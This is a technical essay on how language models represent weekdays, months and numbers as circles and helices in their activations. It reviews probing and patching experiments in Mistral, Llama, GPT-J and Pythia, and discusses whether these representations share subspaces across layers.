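The intervention takes place at the token that names the starting day. Engels and colleagues collected the activations x at that token for all the prompts and found the five directions along which they varied most. Let W be the matrix with these directions as its five rows, so that Wx is a list of five numbers. They then fitted a circular probe, a 2 × 5 matrix P, by minimising

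Σ ‖P W x − circle(day)‖²

where circle(day) is the day's point on the unit circle. Reducing 4,096 dimensions to five first makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of 49 prompts.

To replace Monday with Friday, they built a new activation:

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(Friday) − P W x̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts. The product P W x̄ is the point that the probe reads from that average, and the bracket is the step from there to Friday's point, (−0.90, −0.43). P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns the step into five numbers, and Wᵀ turns those into a full-length vector. Applying the probe to the result gives exactly circle(Friday), as it should. (The printed formula subtracts the full-length average directly from a point with two coordinates. The version here converts the average to the probe's coordinates first, so that the dimensions agree.)

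The formula doesn't use the original activation x. It sets everything outside the probe's plane to its average, which removes any other trace of Monday at that token. The team did this because models sometimes hold the same information in several places, and a leftover trace of Monday could compete with the new Friday. The experiment therefore tests whether the plane is sufficient to convey the day, not whether it is the only place that could.

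Success is measured by a logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. In "Two days from Monday is", with Monday changed to Friday, the original answer is Wednesday and the target answer is Sunday, so the difference is Wednesday's logit minus Sunday's. A negative difference means that the target is now more probable than the original answer, and at −2.32 it is about ten times as probable. Engels and colleagues averaged the difference over the six possible replacements in each of the 49 weekday prompts (294 interventions), and over 1,584 interventions for the months.

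An average score near zero means that the model has lost the day. If a patch erases the original day and puts nothing usable in its place, the model gives the same logits whether the prompt started from Monday or Friday. Changing Monday to Friday is scored as the Wednesday logit minus the Sunday logit, and changing Friday to Monday as the Sunday logit minus the Wednesday logit, so the two scores cancel, as they do for every other pair of days. If the patch instead left the original day intact, the average would be clearly positive for any model that can do the sums.

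### From which layers does the circle affect the answer?

The team intervened at every layer of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, fitting a new probe at each one, and compared the results with those of simpler patches. In the early layers of both models, and on both tasks, changing only the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the target day. Changing the circle usually worked better than copying all five PCA dimensions from that prompt.

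In that last comparison, the circular patch probably did better than the PCA patch because it averaged out the rest of the activation, while the PCA patch left the rest unchanged, including whatever it contained of the original day. Otherwise the result would be surprising, because the PCA patch's five dimensions contain the probe's plane and should carry at least as much of the new day. If this explanation is right, Mistral and Llama keep some usable information about the day outside the five leading directions, and one shouldn't assume that each layer has a single weekday plane.

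The effect fades at layers 15 to 17 because around there attention copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Changing the original token after that is too late to alter the copy. In a separate experiment on Mistral's weekday sums, Engels and colleagues ranked the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) by their influence on the answer at that last token. Four of the top ten were in layers 15, 16 and 18. The starting day and the number of days to add explained 92 to 98 percent of the variation in these four heads' output, and adding the answer to the regression improved the fit by only about one percentage point. These heads therefore seem to move the inputs of the sum to the last token, with later layers computing the result.

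The weekday circle remains visible at the day's own token in later layers, where interventions at that token no longer produce the intended answer. Engels and colleagues plotted a clear circle there at layer 30 of Mistral, more than ten layers after the interventions stopped working. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. With similar questions, changing the day at its own token gave the intended answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. In other sentences, the average activations for the seven days stayed in calendar order at every layer they examined, from 2 to 28.

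The plots of Engels and colleagues show a circle at many layers but not all. This needn't conflict with the result of Gupta and colleagues. The plots show the two directions of greatest variation in the activations at the day token. In these prompts, the number of days comes before the name of the day and also affects those activations. At some layers, the number may cause more variation than the day does, which would hide the circle. Gupta and colleagues first averaged over prompts, which removes much of this variation, and then looked for calendar order in the full space.

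A second circle, for the answer, appears at the last token. It isn't visible in the leading principal components, so Engels and colleagues fitted Mistral's activations at that token with separate terms for each starting day and each number of days, subtracted the fit, and plotted what was left. At layer 25 the remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. Adding the sine and cosine of the answer to the fit explained another 3 percent of the variance at layer 21, 9 percent at layer 25 and 14 percent at layer 29, so the circle explains more of the variance at each later layer tested. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar delay in Llama-3.1-8B, where circular probes worked at the day's own token across layers, but at the last token only from layers 22 to 25 onwards.

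Engels and colleagues took the answer circle as a hint that the model calculates with angles, but Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum by ordinary addition, without the weekday circle. The interventions on the circle are compatible with either account, because they show that later layers get the starting day from the plane but not how those layers use it.

### What the model reads from the plane

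Moving an activation from one day's point to another tests only seven points in the plane. To map the rest of the plane, Engels and colleagues replaced circle(Friday) in the formula with points at radius r and angle θ, using 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, and recorded which day the model ranked highest for each point. They did this at layer 5 of Mistral, for sums that add two, three, four or five days.

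The results indicated that the model takes the starting day from the angle. This supports treating the two coordinates as one variable, since neither gives the angle by itself. It also has a practical consequence for moving a probe between layers. If only the angle matters, a probe that gets the size of the circle somewhat wrong should still work, but one that misplaces its centre may not, because the angles all depend on where the centre is. (The team also plotted phrases such as "very early on Monday" to see whether the spaces between the days have a meaning, a reading that Gupta and colleagues have since disputed.)

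### Using the layer 8 plane at layer 6

In all the interventions so far, Engels and colleagues used each probe at the layer it came from. To compare layers, they took the plane given by the second and third principal components of the SAE's weekday cluster at layer 8, and projected Mistral's activations for the 49 weekday sums into it. The days formed a circle there too. The SAE had been trained on general text, so the same plane contained a circle in both contexts. They then fitted a circular probe inside this fixed plane, which left only a 2 × 2 matrix to fit. That matrix can rotate and stretch the circle but can't move it to another plane.

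They used this SAE probe at layers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and compared it with two others. One was an ordinary circular probe fitted at layer 8 and used at the same five layers. The other was an ordinary probe fitted afresh at each layer. For the two probes from layer 8, the paper gives these average logit differences:

| Probe from layer 8 | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circular probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |
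| SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8 the ordinary probe does slightly better than the SAE plane. It makes the target answer about 13 times as probable as the original one, compared with 7 times for the SAE plane. At layer 6 the ordinary probe's effect is gone. Its average of 0.029 is what one would expect if the patch erased the original day and wrote the new one where the model doesn't use it. The SAE plane works at least as well at layer 6 as at layer 8. Engels and colleagues report that at each of the five layers it was only slightly worse than a probe fitted to that layer.

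They regard this as intriguing evidence that the SAE may have found a "true", or at least a more robust, feature. The SAE plane works at both layers 6 and 8, whereas the ordinary probe alone would have suggested that Mistral moves the weekday circle to a new plane between them.

### Why did the ordinary probe fail?

Engels and colleagues did not test the cause, so the explanations that follow are inferences from how the experiment works.

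Something between layers 6 and 8 must disturb the patched activation, because a poor match between the ordinary probe's plane and layer 6 can't fully explain the result. The same plane works very well at layer 8, and a vector added to the residual stream at layer 6 is still there at layer 8 unless the layers in between counteract it. If those layers added their usual outputs and the patched activation reached layer 8 in the right position, the effect should be close to −2.58.

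A shift of the centre could do that. The probe defined in the paper has no offset term, so it can fit a circle around the origin at layer 8 only if the average activation there reads close to (0, 0). The fit doesn't ensure the same at layer 6. If the team used the layer 6 average when patching at layer 6, the formula would correct for the difference, and the patched activation would at first read as exactly the target day. But the outputs of the next two layers move the average reading from its layer 6 value to the origin. They would move the patched activation the same distance in the same direction, so the whole circle of target days would be off centre by layer 8.

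The harm depends on how far the circle shifts. If it shifted by two radii, all seven days would lie within 30 degrees of a single direction from the origin. Because Mistral's output depends on the angle, nearly every target would then produce one or two neighbouring days, and the average logit difference would be close to zero. The SAE plane may avoid this problem because it comes from the components in which weekday tokens differ. A change that affects all seven days equally, such as the drift of their average from layer to layer, may have little effect in those components. If this explanation is right, both planes could exist at both layers, and re-centring the ordinary probe would fix it.

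The intervening layers may also respond to the patch itself. Suppose layer 6 holds the day in one plane and the ordinary probe writes Friday mostly in another. The next layers then receive an activation with no day in the subspace they read from, plus an unfamiliar vector elsewhere. Their outputs could outweigh the patch or counteract it. If the SAE plane overlaps more with the subspace they read from, they would process the new day normally, and the ordinary probe's failure would reflect a real difference between the subspaces.

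Either problem would be worse if the ordinary probe had adapted to peculiarities of the weekday sums at layer 8, and there are reasons to think it had. Its plane is built from five directions that also vary with the number of days to add, and it was trained on only 49 prompts. Minimising the probe's error will tilt it away from the day's own plane if this makes its output less sensitive to the number. Suppose the day varies along a first axis, and the number of days shifts the activation equally along the first axis and a third. Subtracting the third coordinate from the first cancels the shift. This reads the day well, but the intervention writes along the same tilted direction, so half of what it adds goes into the third axis, which is unrelated to the day. The resulting damage may vary from layer to layer. The SAE plane, by contrast, comes from a billion tokens of varied text, in which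 a weekday rarely follows a number of days.

The five PCA directions may provide a more mundane explanation. The description of the experiment does not make clear whether the team reused the layer 8 directions at layer 6 along with the probe, or computed new ones there. If it computed new ones, a change in the order or sign of the components would be enough to scramble the probe's output, even if the weekday plane had not moved.

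Re-centring the activations and fitting a new probe inside the old plane, the usual checks on a failed transfer, would help decide between these accounts. The principal angles between the ordinary probe's plane and the SAE plane would show how far the probe had tilted.

### How much sharing the SAE plane demonstrates

Patching the SAE plane works at layer 6, but this does not by itself show that Mistral's own weekday circle lies in that plane at layer 6. A day written into the plane at layer 6 normally stays there until layer 8, so the patch could work even if the circle at layer 6 lay somewhere else. Projecting unpatched layer 6 activations into the plane would test this, but Engels and colleagues published such a projection only for layer 8.

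The results at layers 9 and 10 are better evidence. A patch at layer 10 is applied after layers 8 and 9 have run, so it can work only if layers from 10 onwards still read the day from the plane found at layer 8. At layer 10, the SAE probe came close to a probe fitted at that layer. This is evidence that the plane has the same causal role across at least a few layers. It doesn't show that the planes at layers 8 and 10 are identical, since a plane tilted relative to the layer 10 plane can still distinguish all seven days.

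All five layers come before the copying at layers 15 to 17, so they belong to the same stage of the calculation, in which the model holds the starting day at that day's token. They are less than a sixth of Mistral's 32 layers, and the comparison covers only one model, one SAE cluster and the weekday sums. A stricter test would find the weekday plane independently at each layer and then measure the angles between the planes. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained for layers 16 and 24 would have allowed such a test.

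## Is the integer helix the same at every layer?

The helix for whole numbers has the same form at many layers, but the experiments that found this don't show whether it stays in the same subspace. Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly with GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used one formula for the helix throughout, but fitted its matrix, which places the helix in the residual stream, separately at each layer.

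### The formula and its fit

Parts of the helix were already known. In 2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported that models add using waves of different lengths. Long waves give the rough size of the answer, and short ones give properties such as whether it is even. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reported that models represent a number's decimal digits on circles.

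Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the residual stream after layer 0, the first layer. The first principal component rose almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100. This suggested to them that three-digit numbers lie in a different space, so they limited the helix to numbers below 100. They also added a wave with a period of 100, partly because it was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

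The result is the generalized helix:

helix(a) = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) is a list of nine values: the number a itself, then the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For the number 7, the list is

(7, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.90, 0.43)

The third value is zero for every whole number, so the helix occupies at most eight dimensions. The matrix C, which places the helix in the residual stream, has a column of 4,096 numbers for each of the nine values.

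To find C at a given layer, they collected the activations at the token for a in problems of the form a + b, with both numbers between 0 and 99. They reduced these activations to 100 dimensions with PCA, used linear regression to find the matrix that best maps B(a) to the reduced activations, and converted that matrix back to the full 4,096 dimensions. The PCA step should lose nothing, because b comes after this token and can't affect GPT-J's activations there. The prompts therefore produce only 100 different vectors, which fit exactly in 100 dimensions.

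### Does GPT-J use the helix?

The helix could fit well even if the model doesn't use it, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it by activation patching. For example, to test the number 7, one would run GPT-J on 31 + 5, replace the vector at the token "31" with helix(7), and measure how much the logit of 12 rises. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of problems and compared the helix with four other patches: the real vector for the number, its first nine principal components, the same waves without the linear term (a "circle" fit), and a ninth-degree polynomial in the number a. They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest average rise each patch achieved at any layer.

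| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix fit has 86 percent of the real vector's effect and the circle fit has 82 percent, so the linear term contributes little. PCA does worse than either, although its nine directions capture as much of the variation as possible.

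The helix does worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation. The equation is the most informative case because the model only has to copy a. The helix still loses about a third of the effect there, so the activation must contain usable information about the number's identity that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the helix is the main representation for addition, and that other tasks may depend on additional structure. They fitted a separate helix for each task, so the table doesn't show whether the tasks share a subspace.

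Several controls support the result for addition. Patching with the helix had no relevant effect when the numbers were assigned to it in random order, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still beat PCA when patching with the other 20 percent. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activation at a's token did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

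### Adding on a clock face

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add by rotating these circles. They call the method the Clock algorithm, following earlier research on small transformers trained to do modular addition. On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, and 72° is the angle of 2, the last digit of 12. On the period-100 circle, where each unit is 3.6°, the sum is 25.2° + 18° = 43.2°, the angle of 12. The number 112 has the same angle, but its linear term is different.

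A network stores coordinates and not angles, and adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. The standard identities do:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 252° and 180°, they give (0.31, 0.95), the point at 72°.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses circles to add because a number line isn't precise enough. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers that accounted for 99.7 percent of the variance, but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20 percent of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80 percent of them right. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring digits are far apart, so small errors matter less.

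They traced the calculation through GPT-J in four stages:

1. The tokens for a and b each hold a helix for their own number.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the prompt, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads reproduced 84 percent of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of those 20 carry only a and b. The last two stages are distinguished by how their MLPs affect the answer. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 act mostly through later components, while those from layer 19 onwards increasingly change the logits directly. The neurons' inputs show the same split, depending mainly on a and b separately in layers 14 to 18 and mainly on the sum in later layers. At some layers, a helix for a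 + b described the last token better than 27 principal components did.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent are ten too low and 28 percent are ten too high. These answers have the correct positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and only their size is wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines in the model, which leaves their explanation incomplete. They mention a rival method, the "Pizza" algorithm, that some one-layer transformers use on the same kind of circles. Their evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b fits the last token less well than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B.

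### A bag of heuristics instead?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already argued that models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, but also GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They describe a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to one simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest logit.

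For each of the four arithmetic operations, they picked the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers. They then compared each neuron's activity with a list of patterns, such as being active when an operand or result is in a certain range, has a certain remainder, or has certain digits. For each operation, 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one pattern. But the list was long, and an overlap of 60 percent was enough for a match, so some matches may be coincidences.

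The interventions are stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on the problems it applies to, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

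Much of this is compatible with the helix. Consider a neuron whose input is

cos(2π(a + b − 2)/10)

and which fires only when this value exceeds 0.9. The value is 1 when the sum ends in 2 and 0.81 when it ends in 1 or 3, so the neuron fires only for sums ending in 2. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that it reads the period-10 circle. In the same way, a neuron that reads a slow wave will look like a detector for a range of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but call this "only a partial view" because many heuristics build on them. Neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama-3.1-8B support a combined account, since they fire periodically and write to planes with the same period.

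The two accounts still differ in some ways. Nikankin and colleagues' list includes remainders for division by 3, 7 and 13, which match none of the helix's periods. The accounts also disagree about whether the model represents the sum before it starts choosing an answer. The Clock algorithm requires this step, whereas many of the heuristics directly raise the logits of answers. The indirect effects of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 suggest that GPT-J does have an intermediate step. A helix also fits a + b well, but this is weaker evidence, because any group of neurons that together represent the sum's size and last digit would produce such a fit, whether or not the model uses trigonometric identities.

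The answer may vary from model to model. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models probably combine several algorithms, and suggest that Llama's more complicated MLPs may favour different ones. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that when numbers are single tokens, as they are in all these experiments, models trained from scratch on addition can arrive at several strategies.

Which account is right affects how many directions the layers need to share. To use a sum that layer 16 computed, layer 20 has to read at least some of the directions layer 16 wrote it in. A heuristic that raises the answer's logit directly doesn't require the layers to share directions.

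### One formula, a new matrix at each layer

The fits at different layers share only B(a). If GPT-J moved the whole helix into perpendicular dimensions between layers 5 and 10, the regression would find the new matrix, and the helix would fit as well as before. Patching would also still work, because each patch uses the matrix fitted at its own layer.

The paper's appendices don't fill this gap. They compare the columns of C only with one another, at layer 0, where most are nearly perpendicular. They also show that a helix fitted separately at b's token works in patching, but they don't compare its subspace with that of the helix for a, or compare the helices at the operands' tokens with the one at the last token.

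The fitted matrices would be enough to compare layers. One could compute the principal angles between the column spaces of C at two layers, or build a patch with the matrix from layer 5 and insert it at layer 10. Comparing whole subspaces would be safer than comparing single columns, because the linear term and the period-100 sine have a correlation of −0.78 over the numbers from 0 to 99. The regression can therefore shift weight from one to the other with little change in fit, so their columns could differ between layers even if the helix had not moved.

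Even the form of the representation changes at the very start of the network. Patching with the helix works much less well at the input of layer 0, where the vector is the token's embedding, than at the input of layer 1. Patching in another number's real embedding at layer 0 would work perfectly, because it amounts to changing the prompt. So the embedding must contain information that layer 0 uses and the helix misses. Nikankin and colleagues found a likely reason in Llama 3 8B, where the first MLP adds numerical information to each number's token. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8.

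The helix at an operand's token may well stay in the same subspace after layer 0, since the residual stream keeps whatever later layers don't cancel. But patching at that token can test the helix's role only until attention heads have copied the number to other tokens, which in GPT-J mostly happens by layer 14.

The move to the last token is more likely to change the subspace. An attention head multiplies the vector it copies by its own matrix W, so (apart from some rescaling) a helix C B(a)ᵀ becomes W C B(a)ᵀ. This is still a helix with the same periods unless W collapses some of its dimensions, but it now lies in the column space of WC, which need not overlap with the column space of C. A helix should therefore fit well at both tokens whether or not they share a subspace.

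The Clock algorithm also gives a reason for the subspaces to differ. If the heads placed a and b in the same plane with the same orientation, their coordinates would add together. On the period-10 circle, 7 is opposite 2 and 8 is opposite 3, so both pairs would add up to (0, 0), even though 7 + 2 ends in 9 and 8 + 3 ends in 1. Applying the trigonometric identities requires separate coordinates for a and b, so the two should arrive in different planes or orientations. The heads that Nikankin and colleagues identified in Llama 3 8B would allow this, because one copies the first operand and another copies the second, each with its own matrix.

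*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* retested the geometry at the equals sign, at five layers in each of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. It compared several candidate shapes for quantities such as the operands, their digits and the answer, in both addition and multiplication. A "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the number, was best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, and a torus, which combines two periods, was best in another 230. A plain helix with one period was best in only two. This suggests that a constant radius is too simple, at least at this token, but it isn't evidence against the generalized helix's use of several periods.

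The same paper shows that these shapes matter more at some layers than others. When GPT-J solved addition problems, removing the directions that the shapes occupy lowered its accuracy by an average of 1.2 points at layer 4, 39 points at layer 14 and 4.8 points at layer 24. This paper, too, fitted a separate subspace at each layer, and it compared subspaces only between different quantities at the same layer. A more direct test of whether numbers stay in the same subspace is to train a probe at one layer and apply it at the others, as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) did.

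## Can a number probe trained at one layer read the others?

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, a number probe trained at one intermediate layer can read numbers at other layers, including distant ones. The transfer breaks down only at the first and last layers. This is the most direct evidence so far that the model represents whole numbers along some of the same directions from layer to layer. It doesn't show that the full helix stays in the same subspace, or that the model uses the directions the probe reads.

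### A probe for numbers it has never seen

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, developed the first version of the probe for token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A model has exactly one embedding for each number, which rules out an ordinary classifier. Such a classifier learns separate weights for each possible answer, so if the embedding of 437 is in the test set, there is no example from which to learn the weights for "437". Kadlčík and colleagues instead computed the weights from the number itself:

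score(n) = (W_in x) · (W_out s(n))

Here x is the embedding, s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at many frequencies, and W_in and W_out are learned matrices. The probe predicts the n with the highest score. Because s(n) is defined for every number, the probe can predict numbers that were not in its training set.

The team trained this probe 20 times, each time holding out a different twentieth of the numbers. It decoded the held-out numbers from their embeddings almost perfectly in most models of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and did better than a straight-line fit, a logarithmic fit and a probe based on binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero when the team shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so the probe can't fit waves to arbitrary data.

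Štefánik and colleagues simplified the probe by giving each learned coordinate a single wave:

score(n) = Σⱼ aⱼ sin(fⱼ n + φⱼ) · (W x)ⱼ

Training now sets the frequency fⱼ, phase φⱼ and amplitude aⱼ of each wave, and a penalty on the amplitudes discourages unnecessary waves. Suppose two of the coordinates hold the cosine and sine for 7 on the period-10 circle, and the probe has learned the matching waves. These two coordinates then add cos(2π(7 − n)/10) to the score of n, which is 1 for every number ending in 7 and 0.81 for those ending in 6 or 8. Waves with longer periods distinguish 7 from 17, 27 and the other numbers that end in 7.

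The probe therefore works much like several circular probes combined, and it can fail to transfer to another layer for the same reasons. Rescaling the whole activation would not hurt transfer, though, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

### Reading one layer with another layer's probe

For the layer experiments, Štefánik and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 999 in about 700,000 passages of natural text. The passages came from eight datasets in four domains: recipes, dates in legal documents, medical codes and mathematical problems. The training, validation and test sets had no numbers in common, so the probe was tested only on numbers absent from its training data.

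They first trained a separate probe at each layer of six models from the three families. Both sinusoidal probes identified the exact number more than 80 percent of the time in almost every case and more than 90 percent of the time in most, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Most of the weaker results came from the first or last layer.

Separate probes can't show whether the layers share directions, for the same reason that separate helix fits can't. The team therefore applied each layer's probe in Llama 3.2 1B, unchanged, to all the other layers. Except at the first and last layers, the probes transferred very well to both near and distant layers. A similar comparison of more models on arithmetic prompts also generally found strong transfer, though it was weakest in OLMo 2 1B.

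A probe trained at one layer may still pick up peculiarities of that layer. To reduce this problem, Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out. Accuracy was close to 100 percent at the intermediate layers of all six models. This is good evidence that the layers share a component, but the test is easier than transfer from a single layer. When layer 7 is left out, for example, the training data still include layers 6 and 8, each of which differs from layer 7 only by what one layer adds to the residual stream.

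A probe could transfer perfectly between layers even if part of the helix moved. A number's last digit and its size to within four are enough to identify it. Suppose a later layer left the period-10 circle and an accurate slow wave in place but moved the circles with periods 2 and 5 to new dimensions. A probe trained at the earlier layer would get nothing from the coordinates for periods 2 and 5, but the remaining waves would still give the correct number the highest score. Principal angles between the subspaces at different layers would reveal the change.

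### What goes wrong at the first and last layers?

Probes from later layers fail at the first layer even though the information is present there. In the embeddings of Llama 3 1B, the probe of Kadlčík and colleagues misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The embeddings must therefore represent the numbers partly in directions that the probes from later layers don't read.

Štefánik and colleagues looked for the difference in the probes' weights. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, very few of the weights in W were larger than 0.00001, so a small set of waves was enough to identify a number. At the first and last layers, the probes spread their weights over most of the available waves. (One figure caption calls the outer layers "sparser", but the text describes the pattern this way round in two places.)

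They suggest that this comes from training. A model is trained to score the correct next token much higher than any other, which is easier if tokens differ in many directions. The middle layers don't produce these scores directly and may benefit from fewer, more informative directions. Llama 3.2 1B uses the same matrix to embed its tokens and to score them at the output, which would explain why the two ends of the model resemble each other.

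Two other models fit the explanation fairly well. OLMo 2 7B and Phi 4 also use many waves in their middle layers, and probes trained on all layers but one generalized better there. Accuracy still dropped sharply in the earliest and latest layers.

The experiment may also have contributed. A number's embedding is the same in every sentence, so the 700,000 passages provide fewer than 1,000 different embeddings for training, while later layers provide a different vector for almost every passage. At the last layer, the vector at a number's token is used to predict the next token, so the number itself may not need to stay readable.

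### From natural text to arithmetic, but not back

Štefánik and colleagues also compared two sets of probes for Llama 3.2 1B, one trained on natural text and the other on artificial arithmetic prompts. Each set worked well on new numbers in the kind of text it was trained on. The natural-text probes also worked on arithmetic prompts, but the arithmetic probes did not generalize to natural text.

If numbers were in entirely different subspaces in the two kinds of text, neither transfer should work. One does, which suggests a shared component, and the other's failure probably has more to do with how the arithmetic probes were trained. Little changes in a fixed template except the numbers, so a probe can use any direction that varies with them. In a recipe, some of those directions may also vary with the unit or the ingredient. The probe fitted to Mistral's 49 weekday sums may have failed at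 layer 6 for the same reason.

The successful transfer is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 84 percent of the natural-text passages come from the three mathematical datasets, so the natural-text probes were probably trained on many numbers in problems much like sums. Training only on recipes and medical codes would be a stricter test. The failed transfer is a reason to be cautious about the helix, since the fits to GPT-J used only arithmetic prompts and may include directions that matter little in other contexts.

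Long numbers are a clearer case of the same value appearing in different directions. Llama 3 models split 437912 into two tokens, 437 and 912. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to read the earlier pieces of such numbers from the last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, they recovered the immediately preceding piece 99 percent of the time, though accuracy fell close to zero for the fifth piece back. The last token of 437912 therefore holds both 437 and 912. To keep the two apart, like the two operands of a sum, the model must store 437 differently as the preceding piece than as the current token.

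### Why does the number stay readable?

Štefánik and colleagues applied the probe to the separate components inside each layer of Llama 3.2 1B and found that the number representations stayed consistent across layers mainly because the residual stream carried them forward. Within each layer, the final step of attention largely broke up the wave pattern, and the following MLP restored much of it.

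This makes the transfer less surprising. Štefánik and colleagues reply that a model need not preserve the waves, and that earlier research found input tokens to have a negligible effect on the vectors in upper layers. Their result shows that Llama's layers neither erase the number nor obscure it with their own output. To check whether this is specific to numbers, a control experiment could test how well a probe for some other property of a token, such as which animal it names, transfers between the same layers.

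A probe may not transfer across layers if it reads information that the model has to compute. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained probes to read the state of a digit puzzle from a transformer that solves it step by step. The probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly within that range. The paper concludes that this representation of the puzzle first appears at layer 4. A number token's value enters the model with the token, but a sum has to be computed, as the puzzle state does. The transfer of probes for input numbers therefore doesn't show that the answer to 31 + 7 also stays in one subspace.

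### Days and months

In a separate experiment on token embeddings, Štefánik and colleagues trained the new probe on all the days of the week but one and tested it on the missing day. They did the same for the months and for the number words from "one" to "ten". In each of the six models, the new probe correctly identified six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months, while the older probe identified three to seven days and five to ten months. Number words were harder, and in one model the new probe identified only five of the ten.

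These are the team's best scores on the held-out items, so they may be somewhat high. They support the view that the calendar embeddings are circular, but the team did not test calendar probes across layers. The transfer results therefore apply only to integers, although Feucht and colleagues did steer calendar answers with probes trained on addition.

### Do different models represent numbers alike?

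Štefánik and colleagues call number representations almost perfectly universal across models as well as layers. They used representational similarity analysis to compare the embeddings of eight models. In every pair of models, the number embeddings matched more closely than the embeddings of 1,000 randomly sampled tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies were also the same in every model.

Comparisons between models can't show a shared subspace, because each model has its own residual stream and a direction in one has no fixed counterpart in another. They can show at most that the features have similar shapes, and matching frequencies are weak evidence even for that. *Convergent Evolution*, by Fu, Zhou and colleagues, reports strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. The same waves appear without any model, in a list of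 how often each number occurs in text.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe scored 85 at reading a number's last digit from its embedding in a transformer with 300 million parameters. A linear probe scored near 0 on an LSTM (an older type of network that processes text one token at a time) trained on the same data, even though the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger.

Fu and colleagues proved that a wave repeating every ten numbers is necessary for reading the last digit but not sufficient. In their proof, they write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and place it on a line at the point Ar + Bm. With A = 1 and B = 0.001, 437 is at 7.043 and 447 is at 7.044, so the numbers form ten tight groups, one for each last digit. With A = 1 and B = 10, every number is at its own value, and the last digits are mixed along the line. The total strength of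 the waves that repeat every ten numbers is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average position for each last digit, and changing B shifts all ten averages by the same amount.

The LSTM's embeddings are closer to the mixed case. When Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in a transformer, a linear probe could read the last digits. When they replaced each number in the training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the transformer's waves remained intact, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

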